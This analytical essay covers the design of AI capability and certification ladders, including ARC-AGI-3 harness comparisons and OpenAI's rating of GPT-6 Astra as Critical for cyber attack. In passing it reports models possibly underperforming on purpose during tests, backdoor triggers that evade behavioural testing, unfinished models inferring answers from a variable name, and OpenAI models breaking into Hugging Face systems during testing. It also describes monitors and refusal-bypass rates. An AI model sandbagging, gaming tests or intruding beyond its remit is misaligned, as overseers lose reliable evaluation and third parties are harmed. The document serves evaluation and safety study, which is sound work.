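Designers should write exclusions before they see any results. In the AgentStripes trial, the researchers changed how they handled missing evidence after seeing the first levels. Under the old rule, no agent had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the new rule, with the same ratings, nine had zero, 20 had one and one had two. The change was reasonable, and the researchers disclosed it and warned against using the results to rank the agents. But a developer whose certificate depended on those results could fairly have asked whether they wrote the rule with its product in mind.

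The trigger for exclusion must be something that two people can see and agree on. Naik and colleagues plan to revise their least consistent floor to meet this standard. An agent will pass only if the user or the program that called it is told about a failure and what the agent did and did not do. A log that only developers read will no longer be enough. The "standards breach" in the Autonomous AI Scale also needs a clearer definition, because it could cover anything from a missing guard on a robot arm to a missing signature.

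An exclusion should also follow from what the level claims. AgentStripes assumes an agent that can take actions with real effects. If the assessors had assumed agents that only read information, and dropped the floors on approvals and code isolation, ten of the 30 levels would have changed. Neither set of levels is wrong, but if a read-only research assistant misses a level because it has no approval step for payments, that result is of little use to a buyer.

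The same test can justify an exclusion that looks harsh. Three toolkits for building agents failed the safety floors only because a safeguard they offer is switched off by default. Excluding them is fair because the level describes the release as shipped, and many users never change the defaults, even though they could switch the safeguard on. The exclusion would be unfair if the level claimed to describe what a toolkit can do when a careful engineer sets it up.

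Developers also need a way to appeal, because even a clear rule can be applied on the basis of a mistaken finding. AgentStripes lets a developer dispute any rating, and the assessor must record the dispute, the response and any change in the report. That is a good start, but assessors answer disputes about their own findings, and someone else should decide them. RAIL is worse in this respect, because its final review can only lower a level. If an earlier step imposes a cap because of a misread sentence, the reviewer can record an objection but cannot remove the cap.

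In an appeal, the developer argues that the finding is wrong, and the level should change if that is right. With an exception, everyone accepts the finding, but someone decides to use the system anyway. R-BED requires every exception to have a reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and an exception never changes the status of the evidence. A firm that needs Tally to write letters during a staff shortage could make an exception for a month, but Tally's certificate would stay at Level 1.

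## Thresholds that no system can meet or be shown to meet

A badly designed gate can keep out every system, including one that does the job perfectly. Suppose the bookkeeping ladder had a Level 4 that required the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate to be at least 99%. On a test of 100 tasks, a system that gets all 100 right has an interval starting at 96.3%, so no system can earn Level 4. The test would need at least 381 tasks for a perfect score to be enough.

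Designers can catch this mistake by working out what a perfect system would score. Other unreachable thresholds are harder to spot. The test may lack something the system needs, or a condition may exclude the system because of its design, however well it performs. A level may describe something that cannot exist or that nobody can measure, or a claim may cover more cases than any test could check.

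### Tests that withhold something

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out the rules themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

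OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI's figures cover the two settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize later compared two harnesses on the hidden games with GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness preserves its private reasoning and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize published the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

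| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

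If a level required 70%, GPT-6 Astra would fail at every reasoning effort setting with the standard harness and pass at every setting with the provider's. Even with reasoning effort set to none, its score with the provider's harness was 34 points above its best score with the standard one.

With the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps.

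ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every company's model alike. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI defends its settings because they match how it trains its models and how customers use them.

ARC Prize originally also kept harnesses simple to measure the model and not the ingenuity of the people building software around it. The Decoder reports an example from March in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is evidence against software written for one game, but keeping a model's reasoning should help with any long task. François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still bars harnesses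 made for the test, but allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes both results, which is the best solution. A buyer who will run the model with its provider's settings should look at the scores from the provider's harness, while someone comparing companies may prefer those from the standard one. One drawback of the provider's harness is that testers cannot read the reasoning it preserves. Mixing the two sets of scores is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the provider's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November also came from the provider's harness, as Faisal notes.

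Testers can look for a withheld resource by changing the harness but not the model, as ARC Prize did. They can also impose the same restriction on people. The players who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 could remember their own plans. A fairer comparison with the July harness would be a relay in which each person makes one move and hands the next a record of the moves and a short note. If relay teams also played badly, low scores under that restriction would be weak evidence that a system lacks ability.

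A test can reasonably withhold something from a system if the claim being tested includes that restriction. "Can solve unfamiliar games with only its own notes" is a clear claim, and the 62.7% figure measures it. It is a mistake to use that figure to refuse a system a level defined only as "can solve unfamiliar games".

### Conditions on a system's design

A condition can also exclude a system because of how it works. If Level 2 of the bookkeeping ladder barred language models, Tally could not qualify even if it wrote perfect letters. Designers can find such conditions by imagining two systems that behave identically on every task. A condition that only one of them could meet depends on how a system is built.

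Burnell and colleagues deliberately avoid such conditions. Their ten faculties describe what a system accomplishes, not how, so that the framework doesn't favor any method of building AI. They also doubt that testers could examine the model alone, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the model may not be separable from the rest of the system. They accept that a model's measured intelligence therefore depends on its harness (the software and tools around it), and they compare this awkward result to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

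Other proposals do set conditions on design. The scale that reserves half its generality score for having a body limits every chatbot to 0.5, so a gate at 0.6 would exclude them all. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count saved notes as memory, which could likewise exclude an assistant that remembers everything its owner tells it.

Such rules can be hard to apply. In another test of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize let the model write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and one for predicting patrols. Assessors applying a rule against outside tools would argue over whether a program the system wrote mid-game is a tool or part of its own thinking. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players could not run code. That is a good reason not to compare the system's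 scores directly with theirs, but the system still solved the games.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI by nine conditions, one of which is that access to tools must raise the system's average score by at least a fixed amount. This can exclude systems that score very well without tools. Scores cannot exceed 1, so if the required gain is 0.05, a system that averages 0.97 without tools cannot qualify. Requiring a minimum score with tools instead would avoid the problem.

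Some conditions on design are justified because tests of behavior cannot reveal everything that matters. A model with a hidden trigger can give the same answers as a model without one on all the test data. A bank might therefore require that the payment limit be enforced by separate software that the model cannot change, even if the model kept to the limit reliably in testing. The ladder should give a reason like this for each condition on design, so that a developer with a different design can argue that it meets the same need.

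### Levels that are empty or beyond measurement

The highest level of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI requires a system to outperform everyone. Evaluators cannot test every person, so they would have to use a sample. Burnell and colleagues mention the option of requiring a system to match the best score in the sample on every faculty, but warn in a footnote that "it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum value".

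The difficulty is that the best score depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best score will average:

| People tested | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |

A system with 145 points would probably beat everyone in a sample of 100 but lose to at least one person in a sample of 1,000. On average, one person in *n* + 1 can beat the best score in a random sample of *n*, so about five million of five billion adults could beat even the best of 1,000.

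A percentile is easier to establish. Where a field keeps a public record of its best performers, as chess does, a system can also compete against the champion. But the test must allow scores higher than the best person's. If one clerk gets every letter right, no system can outperform that clerk, so the condition should require a score at least as good.

Some top levels are empty by definition. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, proposes six Verification Autonomy Levels for methods that check a language model's work:

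| Level | What the check relies on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the problem | The answer fits the rules |
| L2 | Independent evidence, such as a known correct answer | The answers given are right |
| L3 | A formal method that can settle one property | The answers are right and none is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A formal proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
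| L5 | A method for every property | Impossible |

The important step is from L2 to L3. In one of Yin's mathematical examples, a system answered 2 when the full answer was 0 and 2. An L2 check passed this answer because 2 works when substituted into the problem. Running more L2 checks would not reveal the missing 0, because they test only the answer given. An L3 check solves the equation itself and compares the two sets of solutions.

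Yin gives three reasons why L5 cannot exist. No general method can decide every question about what programs do, claims about the world depend on facts outside any formal system, and some questions have no correct answer. The second reason also rules out L3 and L4 for open-ended work such as fact-checking and medical diagnosis. Yin rates one medical check at L3, but it only applies a standard points score for suspected appendicitis. It can establish the score from a patient's record, but not whether the patient has appendicitis.

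Claims that something is impossible also need checking. Yin's example of a domain for complete checking stops at polynomial equations of degree four because no general formula solves higher degrees, but a checker can tell that a real solution is missing without such a formula. Sturm's theorem, from 1829, gives the exact number of real solutions to a polynomial equation of any degree.

A system at a higher level does not necessarily give better answers, because the levels grade what a pass guarantees rather than how often the answers are right. In three runs, Yin's own system of solving and checking got 16, 15 and 13 out of 20 mathematics problems right, while the language model alone got all 20 right each time.

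L5 will always be empty, whereas some other levels are empty only until technology improves. For example, the highest assurance level for audits of AI companies was not feasible in January 2026 but may become so. Designers can tell these cases apart by trying to describe a system, real or imaginary, that meets every condition of a level. If they can't do so without a contradiction, the level will always be empty.

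### What a finite test can establish

A test always covers fewer cases than the claim it supports. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves one result about when a test can still certify the claim and another about when it cannot.

The encouraging result is that measuring average performance in many environments can take far fewer tests when the environments overlap. Suppose Tally has 1,000 customers, the laboratory wants to know its accuracy for each, and 1,000 results per customer are enough. If the customers' invoices have nothing in common, the laboratory has to test each customer's separately, which takes a million tests. But if the customers all draw on one pool of layouts, and each uses a different half of it, the laboratory can test a random sample from the whole pool and count each result for every customer who uses that layout. This takes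 about 2,000 tests.

The general method weights each result by how common that item is in the customer's work compared with the test sample. The number of tests it needs grows in proportion to

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²,

where *m* is the number of environments, *ε* is the error allowed in each estimate, and *δ* is the allowed chance that any estimate misses by more than that. *V* measures how poorly the best shared sample fits the environment it fits worst. In the example, *V* is at most 1. The method even works for infinitely many environments if a finite set of them comes close enough to all the rest.

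This guarantee holds for any system, however it works inside. But it requires the laboratory to know how often each customer sends each kind of invoice, and it covers only average accuracy.

Passing a sample of tests does not show that a system is right in every case. Imagine two programs that add pairs of 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. One program is always right, and the other is wrong only on a hidden block of 2,000,001 consecutive inputs. A billion tests have only about a one in 9,000 chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the tester cannot tell the programs apart, so any estimate of the number of errors will be off by more than a million for one of them.

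Wu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For inputs of *n* bits, no tester who only sees answers can reliably estimate the number of errors to within *M* for every program of moderate size if

number of tests × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4.

In the example, that rules out any test with fewer than about 2.3 trillion sums. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help. Limiting testers to simple programs doesn't help either, because the faulty program needs only two extra comparisons to find its block.

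Despite the theorem, a certificate can still put an upper limit on a system's error rate. The faulty program gets about one sum in nine trillion wrong, and a random sample could easily show that its error rate is below one in 1,000. No such test can show that the program never fails. That gap matters if an attacker could find the block, or if customers' sums happen to fall inside it.

Testers can sometimes do better if they know more about the system. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs that only report whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different programs of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Someone who could read the faulty addition program would also see the two comparisons. Large neural networks are much harder to read, and nobody has shown that their errors are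 spread as widely across inputs.

### How far the impossibility arguments reach

Majumdar goes further and argues that nobody can soundly certify AGI in general. The argument rightly starts from the premise that a claim of general ability has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. A claim to perform well on any mix of tasks is a claim about the task the system does worst, since the mix could consist of that task alone.

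The stronger conclusions don't follow. One is that if a system fails any task, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make it lose its AGI status. The proof adds more of the failed task to the mix, but this disqualifies the system only if its total failure rate rises above the rate the definition allows. If the definition allows 5%, a system that fails 1% of the time still qualifies after any change affecting up to 4% of the mix. A related theorem about robustness holds only if the definition allows no failures. If rewording the instructions harms performance on 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%, the system still passes.

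Majumdar also argues that no finite set of observations can decide the question for every possible mix of tasks. The proof compares a mix that leaves out a task the system fails with one where that task makes up, say, 6% of the total. It concludes that a tester could do no better than guess. But 100 random tasks from the second mix would include the failed task 99.8% of the time, so a tester could easily tell the two mixes apart.

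A weaker version of the argument is correct. However large the test is, some systems will be too close to the threshold to classify reliably. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from 5.1%, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake, takes about 520,000 tasks. Using Scovel and Steinwart's pair of standards, and accepting either result for systems between them, avoids the problem. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Wang, 2026) takes this approach, defining the cost of certification as the expected cost of distinguishing systems that meet a target from those below a lower threshold, with a controlled chance of error.

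Majumdar's most ambitious argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. Majumdar treats being an AGI as such a property and concludes that no certifier can always be right.

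Rice's theorem assumes programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's definition gives every system a limited budget. If there are finitely many tasks and a computer can simulate them, a tester could in principle run each system on every task until the budget runs out, though this might take far too long in practice.

Even without a budget, the theorem would rule out only a procedure that is right about all programs. It would not prevent a laboratory from certifying one particular system, such as Tally. The laboratory can also accept a small chance of being wrong, which the theorem does not allow. Majumdar therefore concludes too quickly that an AI system could not sensibly judge whether its improved successor is an AGI. The system could run tests and accept some risk of error, as people do.

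Ordinary statistics can support the claim that a system's success rate is below a set threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out when *n* independent trials are enough to show this for one system. They also give a method that stops testing once the evidence is strong enough, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the system truly lacks the capability. They find that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support their negative claims, a serious fault that larger tests would fix.

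### The cost of showing that failures are very rare

Some thresholds could be tested in principle, but the test would need far too many trials. By the rule of three, showing that Tally fails less than once in a billion invoices takes three billion independent trials without a failure. At ten seconds each, one copy of Tally would need about 950 years. A thousand copies could finish in about a year, but someone would have to supply three billion different invoices with known correct answers.

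The threshold should depend on how much work the system will do. If customers will send Tally a million invoices over its lifetime, a failure rate of one in a million means one expected failure. Showing that Tally meets that threshold would still take three million trials without a failure, but a threshold of one in a billion would take three billion, which is 3,000 times the number of invoices Tally will ever receive.

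Separate safeguards can make it easier to show that a failure rate is low. Suppose Tally gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a separate check misses one wrong payment in 1,000. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, one payment in a million will be wrong and get past the check. The laboratory can measure each rate with thousands of test cases instead of millions.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if Tally and the check fail independently. If one in ten of Tally's errors has a cause that also defeats the check, about one payment in 10,000 will go wrong, a hundred times the rate that multiplying gives. Yin warns that a second language model is a poor check because it may make the same mistakes as the first. A certificate that multiplies two failure rates should include tests of the check on errors that Tally actually made.

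### When an unreachable top level is useful

An unreachable top level can be useful as a limit if it is labelled as one. Yin's L5 names the claim that a product can verify anything, and Yin's classification procedure rejects every product for which that claim is made.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI is similar. It covers every skill a human can acquire, so no finite list of games could show that a system meets it. ARC Prize instead uses its tests to measure the remaining gap, and it plans new ones now that leading systems have mastered ARC-AGI-3. After GPT-6 Astra's result, co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. This approach is good for finding weaknesses. But unless ARC Prize states in advance what evidence would be enough, readers can learn little about a system from ARC Prize's refusal to call it AGI.

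A threshold that no system can meet, or be shown to meet, becomes a problem when a decision depends on it. If a firm promises to stop reviewing Tally's letters once Tally is certified never to make a mistake, the reviews will go on forever, which is expensive but safe. Tying safeguards to such a threshold is more dangerous. A rule that requires stronger security once a model "outperforms all humans" might never take effect, because nobody could show that the model had met the condition even if it had. A usable trigger would be outscoring 99% of a named group of specialists, which testers can check with a few hundred people.

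## Ladders for dangerous capabilities

Tally's maker wants it to reach Level 2, so the maker has good reason to give the laboratory a well-built harness and clear instructions. On a ladder of dangerous abilities, a higher level brings restrictions, delay and expense, so a developer can gain from testing carelessly and getting a low score. The burden of proof therefore has to reverse, so that the developer must show that a model has not reached the level. Weak evidence should count against the model.

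Careless testing is hard to spot from the result. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyber attack in 20% of attempts with good tools and plenty of computing power, but in only 2% with poor tools. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is about 82% with the poor tools and 11% with the good ones, so either test could produce a score of 0 out of 10. Even with good tools, ten straight failures show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%.

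OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has rules to reduce the risk that tests understate a model's abilities. Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best software available and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out those abilities. Models may also underperform on purpose during testing.

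A very low score can be a sign of a bad test. One biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) required models to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Both scores were far below the 30% that OpenAI had treated as a sign of danger, but they were also below the 20% expected from picking one candidate at random. The models were not told that exactly one candidate binds, which may have hurt their scores. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model inferred the number of binders from a variable name.

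How sure a developer must be before assigning a level depends on the cost of needless safeguards and the cost of missing a dangerous model. If these would be $10 million and $990 million, the rule for weighing wrong awards against wrong refusals sets the threshold at 1%. The developer should assign the level whenever the chance that the model has reached it is higher than that, so being unable to rule it out is enough reason to act.

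### What the companies' levels require

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyber attack | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
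| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm inside the company or if someone stole it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

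The three leading companies' policies differ most on cyber attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has one cyber level, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category, for which the previous version had left the threshold undecided. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but this version does not commit it to adding safeguards at any particular result.

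OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its levels by the harm that would follow. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but fall below Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if few people could access it.

### Acting before the level is certain

An early-warning threshold is a score below the real threshold that tells a developer to start preparing. It has to leave room for progress between tests and for measurement error:

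warning threshold = real threshold − expected rise before the next test − margin for error.

If the real threshold is a score of 60%, scores rise by about 8 points between tests and the margin for error is 5 points, the warning should come at 47%. A lower warning threshold gives more time but more false alarms. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds of this kind. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed one for cyber attack, although the company judged that the model had not reached the capability level itself.

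An early-warning threshold fails when abilities jump past both it and the danger threshold between one model and the next. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on a test made from recently disclosed software flaws. If the warning threshold had been 15% and the danger threshold 30%, Sol would have scored below both and Astra above both. Testing partly trained versions of a model would help catch such a jump earlier.

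OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", test scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. Reaching one prompts a review but does not decide the level. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four biological prediction tests that OpenAI used to look for Critical ability. It came closest on a test about packaging the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a near miss is weak evidence that a model is safe.

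Developers have also imposed a level's safeguards without deciding whether a model had reached that level. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third safety level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. A model crosses the threshold for this level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold. It tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers that define the model) and added protections against this kind of misuse. Waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model with weaker safeguards while the studies went on.

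### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that after early tests and expert assessments the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for cyber attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

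Astra did better than its predecessor on every main cyber test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same kind of task with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploiting known flaws in a wider range of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software similar to OpenAI's own internal tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
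| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The perfect score overstates Astra's ability to exploit flaws it has not seen before. In one ExploitBench task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. This is why OpenAI built the test that uses newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

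The Critical level concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so none of these scores can establish it. OpenAI's experts therefore asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or technical direction. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

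The security company Irregular, an outside tester, reached a more cautious conclusion after running FrontierCyber. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Astra did break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's sandbox, one of its main protections, switched off. The two studies used different targets and possibly different amounts of computing, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

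OpenAI was right to assign the Critical level on incomplete evidence, because the level exists to trigger safeguards. If it were an award that developers wanted, an assessor could reasonably refuse it. One route to Critical requires exploits for "many" well-defended critical systems, but OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system in its own expert-led tests. The other route requires new strategies for complete attacks, and an exploit for one program is only part of such an attack.

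The decision was still largely a matter of judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs the test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI has not published how many systems would count as "many". Another developer could call its own model High on the same results, and outsiders would have no rule to prove it wrong.

### From the level to the safeguards

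OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra came before the final rating. From 7 August, the company required isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It paused any work on the model that did not meet the new requirements.

The framework's rule to halt development could have stopped more work than OpenAI did. OpenAI let compliant work continue, which may fit the rule, since the halt ends once the company has specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI had also not yet concluded that the model was Critical. But a promise to halt is weaker than it sounds, because the company writes the standard, decides whether it has met it and profits from resuming work.

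The slowdown also happened partly because other OpenAI models, while being tested on ExploitGym, had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) on the latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The incident shows why safeguards for testing need to be in place before the test has produced a level.

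The monitoring uses other AI systems to check a model's reasoning and actions. If these systems detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, an expense that a developer avoids if it underrates its model.

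OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with further restrictions. The public version helps with tasks such as reviewing and repairing code, but refuses more advanced ones such as writing a working exploit to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got broader access first. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and uses monitoring that can stop a task in progress.

Developers also need evidence that their safeguards work. On prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, if attempts were independent. Real attackers also face account checks and monitoring, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack, but it shows why OpenAI cannot rely on refusals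 alone. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no maximum risk, so deciding whether safeguards are sufficient also depends on the company's judgment.

The safeguards a level requires can also change. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. The exception limits OpenAI's disadvantage when a rival is less careful, but it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company's behavior.

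OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still planning the revision on 18 August, and it rated Astra under the 2025 definitions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. Safeguards for a ladder's top level should be ready before a model reaches it.

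### A shared threshold for cyber attack

Anterola and colleagues want every company to use the same minimum thresholds, which they call floors, so that outsiders can compare and check them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. For cyber attacks, the proposed floors rise from multi-step operations to finding flaws independently, and then to complete attacks on well-defended targets.

The lowest floor uses The Last Ones, a simulated break-in to a company network with 32 steps. A model reaches the floor if it completes the whole attack even once in a fixed number of trials, using up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per trial. The results that Anterola and colleagues collected show a clear change in 2026:

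| Model | Release | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The table shows that both successful models could complete the attack, but it does not establish which was better. Two models that each succeed 40% of the time would differ by at least four successes in ten attempts about 11% of the time by chance.

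Drawing the line at any complete attack means nobody has to defend a number such as 5% or 10%. It also puts the line where results changed from no successes to some. A 32-step attack is unlikely to succeed by luck, so one genuine success is strong evidence of ability. Testers should still check that the model did not exploit a fault in the simulation.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one noisy result doesn't decide the level. This adds no protection, because the lower end is above zero after any success (about 0.3% for one success in ten). The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring one complete attack.

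The bigger problem is that ten failures in ten trials don't rule out a success rate of 5%. A model with that true rate would fail all ten about 60% of the time and stay below the floor. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless list the models with no successes in ten as having a rate below 5%. Requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 5% would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would need 59 failures in a row. A leading developer could easily afford those runs, which would cost between $59,000 and $295,000 at the full token limit and Astra's list prices, depending on the mix of input and output.

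The token limit matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A criminal group or government could spend more than the testers did. But the simulation is easier than many real networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks lack some real-world defenses. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

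Access affects the danger too. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They compare the total with and without AI, then multiply the AI-assisted harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. Under their main assumptions, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

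These figures are too uncertain to base a release decision on. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including the exposure factors. The $1 billion comes from a California law, where it applies to a single incident rather than a yearly total. Their lowest floor does not depend on the calculation, which is a strength. The formula is still useful for working out what an auditor should measure, such as how often a banned user gets through identity checks.

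Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biology but found too little evidence to defend a number. For automated AI research, they propose looking for a break in the trend of AI progress. This would give a company a common measure of acceleration, although the break might become clear only after the faster progress had begun.

Nobody can yet enforce these shared minimum standards. Under the California law, a company can face penalties for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard that other companies meet.

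### Risk tiers in the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is one route to common requirements. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers may also use other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Developers must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin.

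The code leaves the thresholds to each company, so two companies can both comply while using quite different ladders. The requirement to include a tier the model has not reached is useful because it makes a developer plan for the next level. This matters when a model reaches the top of a ladder, as Astra did when it reached Critical, the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

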